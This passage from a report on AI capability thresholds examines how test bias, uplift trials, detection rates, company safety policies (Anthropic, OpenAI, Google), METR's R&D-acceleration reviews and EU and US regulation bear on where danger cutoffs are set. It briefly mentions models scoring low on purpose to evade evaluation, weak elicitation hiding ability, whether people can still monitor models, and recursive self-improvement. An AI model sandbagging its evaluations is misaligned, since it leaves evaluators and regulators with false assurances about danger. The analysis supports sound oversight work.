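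How long a company can rely on its last trial depends on how fast the bias changes. Suppose a trial narrows the bias interval in the running example to −4 to +4, and each end could then move outward by 1 point a month. If every bias in the interval is equally likely, the cutoff is 46.8 just after the trial and 42 six months later. A new model that scored 45 could go ahead without safeguards for about two months after the trial, but would then need them until the next trial.

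*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) has already revised part of the Active Site result by re-examining participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the DNA task, participants first had to pick the right pieces from a set of 17. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right ones, but many had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 went on to use the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate for the hands-on step from 21% to as much as 41%.

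Poor advice therefore explains some failures that might have looked like a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could show more uplift.

Shorter trials could help fill the gaps. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight. Comparing two models avoids a problem with trials that deny one group any AI. METR (2026) suspected that one such trial of software developers was missing the heaviest users of AI, mainly because developers now expect so much help from it. However, a comparison with an older model measures the growth in uplift but not the total.

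### What the trial changed

People learn little from a trial whose result they could predict. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the Active Site results came out. They asked 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would finish all three core tasks.

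| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Skilled forecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work and were furthest off, though with only 17 of them the comparison is uncertain.

Three months later, 65 of the respondents saw the results and re-estimated the chance of a major outbreak caused by people in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimates, 30 leaving them unchanged and 9 raising them. The estimates also moved much closer together, but not only because of the trial, since the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts.

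The $1.9 million trial lowered the estimate only from 0.3% to 0.2%, but its value also depends on what it might have found. The respondents said that if a repeat of the trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%. That result would change the decision of a policymaker who would demand stronger safeguards at 0.5%, although the actual result did not. For such a policymaker, the trial was worth running if the higher result had a reasonable chance of occurring.

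### Waiting, and releases that nobody can reverse

Righetti limits the proposal for two trials a year to releases that a developer can meaningfully reverse. A few months at higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten safeguards afterwards. A developer can't do that once it has published a model's weights.

The difference changes how sure a decision-maker should be before release. Suppose a perfect study of the model that scored 45 will report in six months, the decision covers a year, and costs again build up evenly. Waiting for the study costs half a unit if the model is safe. Releasing the model at once costs 4.5 units if it is dangerous and the developer can withdraw it after six months, but the full 9 units if the weights are public:

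reversible release: release now if 4.5*q* < 0.5 × (1 − *q*), which means *q* below 10%

published weights: release now if 9*q* < 0.5 × (1 − *q*), which means *q* below about 5%

The coming study halves the break-even probability when release is permanent but does not change it when release is reversible. If the study took only one month, the break-even probability for publishing the weights would fall to about 1%, because the developer would give up so little by waiting. A developer should therefore be most reluctant to publish weights when good evidence is about to arrive.

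A developer can withdraw a model after release but can't undo a catastrophe that happens first. The calculation allows for this only by spreading the chance of catastrophe evenly over the year. If attackers rushed to use a model before the developer restricted it, most of the danger would come in the first weeks, and the option to withdraw it later would be worth much less.

Acting on a study also requires safeguards that work. Righetti thinks the filters that block dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. If a developer started building them only after an alarming result and left the model available for four more months, the cost in the example would rise from 4.5 units to 7.5. Righetti recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, as some companies have done. Using the filters early also gives developers time to make them block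 fewer harmless questions.

### How testing effort affects the delay

According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, developers leave safety buffers because evaluators can't test constantly, and they measure these buffers in months or in the computing power and efficiency of training. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how the quality of testing affects the time between a model crossing the danger threshold and anyone noticing.

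Their model puts danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the line at 5, and AI systems advance by one level in each period. Each test looks for a particular level of danger, and evaluators take the highest level they detect as their estimate. If tests detect danger at a constant rate *k* per level, then:

chance that evaluators have missed the crossing = e^(−*k* × levels past the line)

Bova and colleagues compare two detection rates, one four times the other. Values for *k* of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. They also consider what happens if testing nearly stops above level 6, perhaps because nobody has paid for tests of more severe dangers:

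| | Average delay | Chance of never detecting the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| High rate throughout | 0.5 periods | almost 0 |
| Low rate throughout | 1.5 periods | just under 10% |
| High rate up to level 6 | just under 0.5 periods | about 10% |
| Low rate up to level 6 | 1.27 periods | about 40% |

The averages cover only the crossings that evaluators detect, so the delay in the last row looks shorter than the one two rows above it. Quadrupling the detection rate cuts the delay to a third. Stopping soon after the line is more harmful, because evaluators lose later chances to notice what they missed. Testing only beyond the line also works badly, because evaluators would get little warning as models approached it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers.

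The model also shows how far testing can replace a safety margin. On the running example's scale of 100, one level would be 10 points. At the high detection rate, ability would rise about 12 points past the line before evaluators had a 90% chance of detecting the crossing. At the low rate, it would rise about 46 points. A developer with weak tests would need to start that much earlier to get the same protection. The detection rates are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that estimating them from real evaluations would be difficult.

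A more serious limitation is that the model assumes no false positives, so its tests can only understate danger. If tests can also overstate it, relying on the highest result becomes risky. With 20 independent tests that each had a 5% chance of wrongly indicating danger, at least one would do so 64% of the time. Evaluators would then have to split the budget between new tests and checking alarms. They would also need to check alarms well before a deadline, because Bova and colleagues warn that people under time pressure may try to explain a warning away.

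## How developers have acted when tests could not settle the question

Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too little time for most studies that would narrow the bias interval. What they do in the meantime depends on who has to prove what. One default is to apply safeguards unless the evidence rules out danger. The opposite default is to apply them only if the evidence establishes danger. The running example has a danger line at 50 and a bias interval from −12 to +12, so the two defaults work out like this:

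| Settled score | Possible real-world ability | Safeguards unless the evidence rules out danger | Safeguards only if the evidence establishes danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 24 to 48 | no | no |
| 45 | 33 to 57 | yes | no |
| 55 | 43 to 67 | yes | no |
| 65 | 53 to 77 | yes | yes |

The cutoff is 38 under the first default and 62 under the second. Shifting the burden of proof moves the cutoff by the full width of the bias interval, even though the test and its results stay the same.

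### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, while acknowledging that it had not determined whether the model had reached the danger threshold that required them. That threshold was an earlier version of the one for novices seeking chemical or biological weapons, and it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time required the stronger safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if Anthropic had not yet established that the model was "sufficiently far below" it.

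Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. These results did not show that a novice could build a weapon with its help. But Anthropic was no longer confident that its model was well below the threshold, as it had been with Sonnet 3.7. It also noted that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it.

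Tests that can't settle one question may still settle others. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not need the next, even stricter level of safeguards. It kept Claude Sonnet 4, whose scores had risen less, under the old safeguards. In the running example, a model that scores 45 has an ability of at most 57, so it might be over a threshold of 50 but can't be over one of 80.

To avoid missing a danger, Anthropic put the burden of proof on itself and accepted some false alarms. The new safeguards included classifiers, AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that could help with biological weapons. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some harmless requests and moderately increase its computing costs. It also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft.

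Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards partly because of the evidence about that model. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had also already decided to use them on its next leading model, even without an established need, because it wanted practice before the need was certain.

A rule of this kind ignores the burden the safeguards impose. Its cutoff of 38 is the limit that the expected-cost rule approaches as a missed danger becomes infinitely worse than a false alarm, and "sufficiently far below" would lower the cutoff further. Ignoring the burden is easy to defend when the safeguards are a filter on one narrow subject, but harder when they mean stopping work on a model.

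Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was more mechanical, relying on evaluations chosen in advance and a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024, explaining that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too conservative, and that the science of evaluation was not yet advanced enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It replaced them with an overall argument that a model is far enough below the danger threshold. Such an argument can draw on more evidence than a fixed cutoff, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

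Anthropic reserved the right to remove the safeguards if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. In September 2026, it still concluded only that a later model, Mythos 5.1, "may cross" the equivalent threshold. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the protections it introduced in 2025.

### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

OpenAI adopted a similar default during 2025. In April it reported that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That ability defines its High level in biology, but OpenAI did not yet classify the models as High. In July it classified ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and other software, as High. It said it was doing so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice that much. It treated GPT-5 the same way a month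 later. In February 2026 it extended the approach to hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

Between April and July, the default changed from treating a model on the cusp of the danger threshold as below it to treating a model whose capabilities were uncertain as above it.

The same default is more disruptive at the Critical level, where safeguards must be in place during development and not just before release. OpenAI applied it to Astra in August 2026 and paused some internal work before concluding that the model had reached Critical. If it had waited for that conclusion, its staff would have spent the intervening weeks working with a Critical model under weaker security. One correct precaution is limited evidence for the default, because a company that treated every model as dangerous would never miss a dangerous one.

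In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company might have to err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax constraints only when it had more evidence, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI frames AGI as a political and economic question*. This approach makes restrictions easier to add than to remove. If more test runs can't narrow the range of possible test bias, the evidence needed to relax a constraint may take years to arrive, so a temporary precaution can become permanent.

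### Google's alert thresholds

Google's framework sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google investigates further and prepares a response, but it need not apply the full safeguards at once. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with hacking but not the critical level. It responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

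Suppose the alert threshold in the running example is 38. If a model scored 45, Google would study it more closely and prepare a response plan, but would apply the full safeguards only once it had evidence that the model's ability was over 50. This is much like the conditional pass that ILAC offers to measurement laboratories. A false alarm is less of a burden than it would be under Anthropic's 2025 rule, but if the model is dangerous, people can misuse it while the study continues. This approach works best when Google can finish the study and the safeguards quickly.

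For the critical level itself, a developer may instead assume that a model falls below it until tests show otherwise. Google said in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below its critical level for weapons because it "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". Under that wording, a model that helped with some stages some of the time would still count as below the level.

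### Anthropic makes its promises conditional

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its policy commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It attributed the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

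The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay development or deployment in only two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
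- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if Anthropic can't tell how close its competitors are or how careful they are being, and it expects to lack this information in many cases. Doubt about competitors therefore leaves it free to continue, whereas in 2025 doubt about Opus 4's ability obliged it to apply safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

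Anthropic must still meet some requirements if it judges that AI poses a high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models pose much of that risk anyway. It must publish an analysis of its competitors and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. It must also acknowledge when its own models pose significant risk in absolute terms.

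### A threshold met on expectation

The threshold for automating AI research matters because AI that speeds up its own development could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers it met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation.

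Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which more computing power and better methods each bring a threefold gain:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold gain

year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain

Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold and revised it in April and July 2026. The July revision dealt with a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall rate of progress unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might well continue without accelerating. There is a good argument for that reading, but a company invites suspicion when it revises a threshold it is approaching.

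In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

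In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning.

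To estimate the acceleration, METR placed a small team at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where it interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results, which compare recent progress with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier rate |
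|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

More data could narrow the confidence interval, but it wouldn't settle which analysis is right. METR says the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), so it may not carry over to messier work.

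Anthropic's policy compares progress with the fastest rate the company has seen in the past and with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, so the rate without AI would be about 1.2 and progress would need to reach 2.4 to double it. On METR's central figures, Anthropic had not yet observed the required doubling, but 2.4 is well within the range that METR considers plausible.

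Anthropic's next statements are consistent with this. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces them through the documents the company filed before selling shares to the public. In one filing, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it stated in another filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. Zinner notes that the two statements can both be true, since the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

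Acting on expected capability lets a developer prepare before its models cross a threshold, instead of noticing only afterwards. Suppose a model in the running example has a settled score of 45 and the evaluators have narrowed the bias interval to −4 to +4. Its ability is between 41 and 49, which is below the line. If ability rises by 2 points a month, models six months later will be between 53 and 61. A developer following a rule based on expectation would start preparing now, while one following a rule based on observation would do nothing yet. However, forecasting growth adds a second source of error. If growth could be anywhere from 0 to 2 points a month, the range after six months is 41 to 61, so the forecast can't show whether models will have crossed the line.

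Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which supports Anthropic's forecast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from a naive extrapolation that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive their own development, may be less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong.

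It is less clear what the November decision obliges Anthropic to do. Its policy lists preparations for this threshold, such as logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for problems. But Anthropic must get outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only once a *model* crosses the threshold, and it does not think Mythos 5.2 has. The promise to delay covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", but it applies only given the evidence about competitors described above.

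Outsiders can't easily check the decision. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, but it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has little basis for disputing METR's judgement.

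### The case for strict cutoffs

Supporters of strict cutoffs can point out that capability tests are becoming less reassuring. Many biology tests can no longer rule out danger because leading models outscore experts on them, and METR has the same difficulty in its own field. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

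Strict cutoffs also look better when safeguards are cheap. Suppose that, instead of withholding the model in the running example, the developer can add a filter that preserves 90% of the benefit, so that a false alarm costs 0.1 units instead of 1. Suppose too that the filter is imperfect and prevents only 80% of the harm, which is 7.2 of the 9 units. With *p* as the probability that the model is dangerous, the filter is worth using when:

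7.2 × *p* > 0.1 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* above about 1.4%

Without the filter, the break-even probability was 10%. A cheap safeguard can therefore be worthwhile even if it sometimes fails and the model is very probably safe. This is the best justification for what Anthropic did with Opus 4. The same reasoning does not justify every safeguard, because pausing a training run costs far more than filtering answers about biological weapons.

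### Refused work and harmless scores

Safeguards can also block more legitimate use than their designers intended. In 2025 Anthropic expected its classifiers to affect only a narrow range of requests, and it allowed vetted users exemptions from some of them. But when it launched Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions. This harms researchers whose legitimate questions go unanswered, and there may be many of them for every person who wants to build a weapon. Raising the cutoff is one way to reduce this harm, but improving the filter is often better, as Anthropic's later reduction in diverted biology questions suggests.

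Another argument for leniency is that high scores may not lead to real harm. Active Site's laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices, which gives some support to a higher cutoff for novices using models like those of mid-2025. The trial provides much less evidence about newer models or more skilled users.

### Competitors who don't hold back

The argument from competition has changed company policy more directly than either of these. If every bias in the interval is equally likely, the expected loss for the model with a settled score of 45 is 0.71 units if it is withheld and 2.6 if it is released. If a competitor were about to release an equally dangerous model, and withholding this one would therefore prevent only a quarter of the harm, the expected loss from releasing it would fall to 0.66, making release slightly better.

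However, users may also be able to get the benefits from the competitor. If withholding the model also gives up only a quarter of the benefit, the expected loss from withholding it falls to 0.18, and withholding is clearly better again. In this calculation, competition favours release only if the competitor's model replaces a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. That could be true of a catastrophe that an attacker needs only one capable model to cause.

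Anthropic's argument relies more on a long-term risk, that a careful developer that falls behind will lose its influence over how others behave. That loss could be serious, but nobody can measure it well, and a company has an obvious interest in concluding that the world needs it to stay in front. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-sale documents as showing that it will not slow down alone. On this reading, Anthropic also presents self-improving AI as the core of its business plan and warns that without such AI it will lose to its rivals.

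A simple example shows why even developers who care only about society could end up in a bad position. Two developers each have a model that scores 45, and the models have the same unknown ability. If the models are dangerous, releasing one or both does society 9 units of harm. If they are safe, withholding each one does 1 unit of harm, because users can't replace it with the other.

| Decisions | Expected cost to society |
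|---|---|
| Both withhold | 1.4 |
| Both release | 2.6 |
| One withholds, the other releases | 3.3 |

Each developer should withhold its model if it expects the other to withhold, and release it if it expects the other to release. Neither gains from breaking an agreement to withhold, so the main obstacle is their lack of confidence in each other. Real companies also compete for money and status, which would give them a reason to break the agreement and make outside checks more important.

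OpenAI has proposed an agreement of this general kind. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) sets out the two main principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Developers would therefore bear the burden of proof, as Anthropic did in 2025, but the requirement would apply to every company at once.

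OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each correct next token)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4. Evaluators can measure this precisely without elaborate prompts or tools, which removes several of the usual reasons tests understate ability. But predicting text is a very different task from breaking into a network. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do in the real world if one has better tools or more training as an agent. Companies that all use perplexity can compare their scores, but those scores may still misstate their models' abilities by different amounts.

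The first threshold in OpenAI's proposal would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that the proposal gives no figure for this threshold and doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), from the website ai-today.org, explains that a score might show when a model needs extra scrutiny, but reviewers would still need a separate way to decide whether people can monitor it well enough. As evidence of good faith, OpenAI points to its September 2026 pause in training and testing its most capable models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost".

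### Which results would change a company's mind?

Outsiders can judge any of these rules only if they know which test results would have changed the decision, and critics complained in 2025 that companies seldom disclosed this. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI classed it as below High without explaining how it used the scores to estimate uplift. Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests about weapons but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic described Sonnet 4's gains as more modest than those of Opus 4, but a weaker model can still exceed the threshold.

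The critics also suspected that weak elicitation was making models look safer than they were. Anthropic reported that a version of Claude Sonnet scored 0.21 on part of one AI research benchmark. METR had previously got 0.51 from the same version, though Anthropic warned that the two figures weren't directly comparable. Google's score on its own AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when Google counted several attempts instead of one. If the cutoff were anywhere between those two figures, whether the model passed would depend only on the number of attempts counted.

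Others replied that high thresholds are defensible if the tests measure little of what matters. The tests of 2025 rarely required a model to keep track of a long project or learn as it worked, and those abilities may explain much of the difference between scoring well and doing useful work. If so, a model could beat experts on a test and still be far from dangerous.

This reply works only if the evidence shows which way the tests err. If the tests in the running example were known to overstate ability, with a bias between 0 and +24 and every value equally likely, the expected-cost cutoff for a settled average would be 52.4. That is slightly above the danger line, so leniency would be justified. If the direction of the error were unknown, with a bias anywhere from −24 to +24, the cutoff would be 30.8, which would justify strictness.

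The reply also doesn't answer the original complaint. A company that believes its tests overstate danger can still publish the score at which it would act and explain why it chose that score. And if the scores mean very little, it is hard to see why Anthropic should have relied on them to treat Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently. In its current policy, Anthropic concedes part of the point. It accepts that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and concludes that third parties should probably decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

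## How regulators place cutoffs and argue for them

The European Union, California and New York leave developers to set and explain their own danger thresholds. None of the three has set a cutoff itself by naming an ability, a test and a score. In late 2026, American politicians were arguing over whether the government should set the thresholds instead.

### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra, binding duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale harm that only the most advanced models could cause. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives August 2, 2025 as the start date for these duties, and GPAI Safeguards, a compliance website, gives August 2, 2026 as the end of the grace period before enforcement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code of practice is voluntary. Developers that sign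 it get a straightforward way to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this by other means.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the EU's AI code that deals with dangerous abilities. Developers who sign the code must divide each major risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be above what the model has reached. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin. If it isn't, they must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again. The code sets no figures for tiers or margins, but developers must justify theirs in a report to the AI Office. The report must also describe the conditions under which the justification would fail, which is close to what critics of company policies asked for in 2025.

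The code is more specific about elicitation. Evaluators must get at least as much out of a model as the relevant attackers could, and give it the tools its users are likely to have. Evaluators also need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough staff to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The code suggests that 20 working days is long enough for most tests.

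The code lists "under-elicitation", which makes a test understate ability, as one reason for a safety margin. Another is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which could reveal errors in either direction, so the code only implies that overstatement is a reason for a margin. It addresses overstatement more clearly in its standards for good tests, which suggest keeping test questions out of the training data and documenting how a test differs from the real world.

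This imbalance can have little effect. In the running example, the expected-cost cutoff for a settled average is 40.4, and a developer that ignored overstatement and considered only biases from −12 to 0 would set it at 39.2. The imbalance matters more when evaluators have ruled out understatement. The cutoff should then be 51.2, which a safety margin cannot produce because it can only make a cutoff stricter than the danger line.

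The code also has a shortcut that partly avoids the problem of bias. A developer can skip some of the work if its new model scores no higher than a model whose risk it has already found acceptable. Comparing the two scores gives:

difference in scores = difference in ability + difference in bias + noise

If the test misjudges the new model and the older reference model by the same amount, the errors cancel out. But suppose both score 40, and the test is accurate for the older model but understates the new one by 12 points. The new model's true score is then 52, and the comparison hides a danger. The code specifies a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement errors. However, a model that was on sale before the code appeared can serve as the reference without a full assessment, so an old mistake could carry over to new models.

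### American states and Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law lets developers set these thresholds themselves, which gives them a reason to write vague ones that are easier to comply with. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

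New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. The state legislature first passed a version that banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that, across the states, the strictest bills similarly failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It would require the largest developers to hire a government-licensed independent verifier to judge whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that this draft would impose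 a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws.

Two days after that report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate asking for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. They also wanted states to keep the right to go further. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed six principles, including mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

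The most detailed proposal for a government danger line is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned paper that names no senator or party as its source. It calls for a common hazard scale modelled on US government categories for nuclear facilities and for laboratories handling dangerous germs. Federal agencies would define the levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, list the safeguards for each, and publish the scale within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models.

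| | Who sets the danger line | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | The developer, with reasons | Outside evaluators in most cases, and the AI Office |
| California and New York | The developer, in a published framework | Mainly the developer |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The developer, subject to a verifier's judgement | A licensed verifier that the developer hires |
| Hazard scale (proposed) | Federal agencies | Federal examiners |

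A common scale would stop one company from calling an ability acceptable while another calls it dangerous. It would not remove bias from the tests examiners would still need to place a model on the scale. Six months may also be too short. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the main requirements of a different federal blueprint relied on evaluation methods that did not yet exist and would take years to build.

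The White House has a framework for reviewing models before wide release. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the White House had shared only high-level details with a few companies, and a nonprofit had sued to obtain the text. Without the text, outsiders can't judge whether any cutoff in the framework is too strict or too lenient.

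### Computing power as a first filter

Governments do set one number themselves, which is the amount of computing that brings a model under the rules. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's law starts at 10²⁶. A common estimate of the total is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

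Training a model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU's cutoff.

This count avoids the biases of capability tests. It doesn't depend on how well anyone prompts the model or how tidy the tasks are, and the model can't lower it by performing badly on purpose. A developer can also estimate it before training begins. But it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. Koessler and colleagues call it a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, suitable for choosing which models deserve a closer look but not for deciding whether to release them.

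The link between computing and danger also changes over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability threefold each year, matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, too few to trigger the EU's presumption. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models also cross the threshold. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) reported that the EU's threshold captured all the leading models of the time. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, and suggested raising it or adding other criteria, such as ability.

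A filter should be set low, even if it catches many harmless models, because the models it catches only face more scrutiny. In the running example, suppose testing a model costs 0.05 units and reliably prevents the 9 units of harm from a missed danger. Testing is then worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds about 0.6%, while full safeguards are worthwhile only above 10%.

Some rules also use a company's size to decide who is covered. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the FRONTIER Act, explains that the act's strictest duties would apply to roughly five companies, those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An earlier federal draft had used revenue alone, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained leading models without any duties. Size indicates whether a company can afford the work, but it is an even weaker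 indicator of danger than computing.

### Why risk estimates should not decide the danger line

A regulator could instead start with an acceptable level of risk and work out which capabilities would push risk above it. Koessler and colleagues favour using risk thresholds this way to help set capability thresholds, but not as the only consideration.

Suppose, as an invented example, that society will accept a 1% chance per year of a particular catastrophe. Analysts expect eight people to attempt it, each with a 0.125% chance of success if they have help from a model with an ability of 50. The total risk is then about 1%, which puts the danger line at 50. If the chance of success doubles with every 5 points of ability, the line should be at 40 for 32 attackers and at 60 for two. A fourfold error in the number of attackers therefore moves the line by 10 points, nearly as much as the largest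 possible bias in the test.

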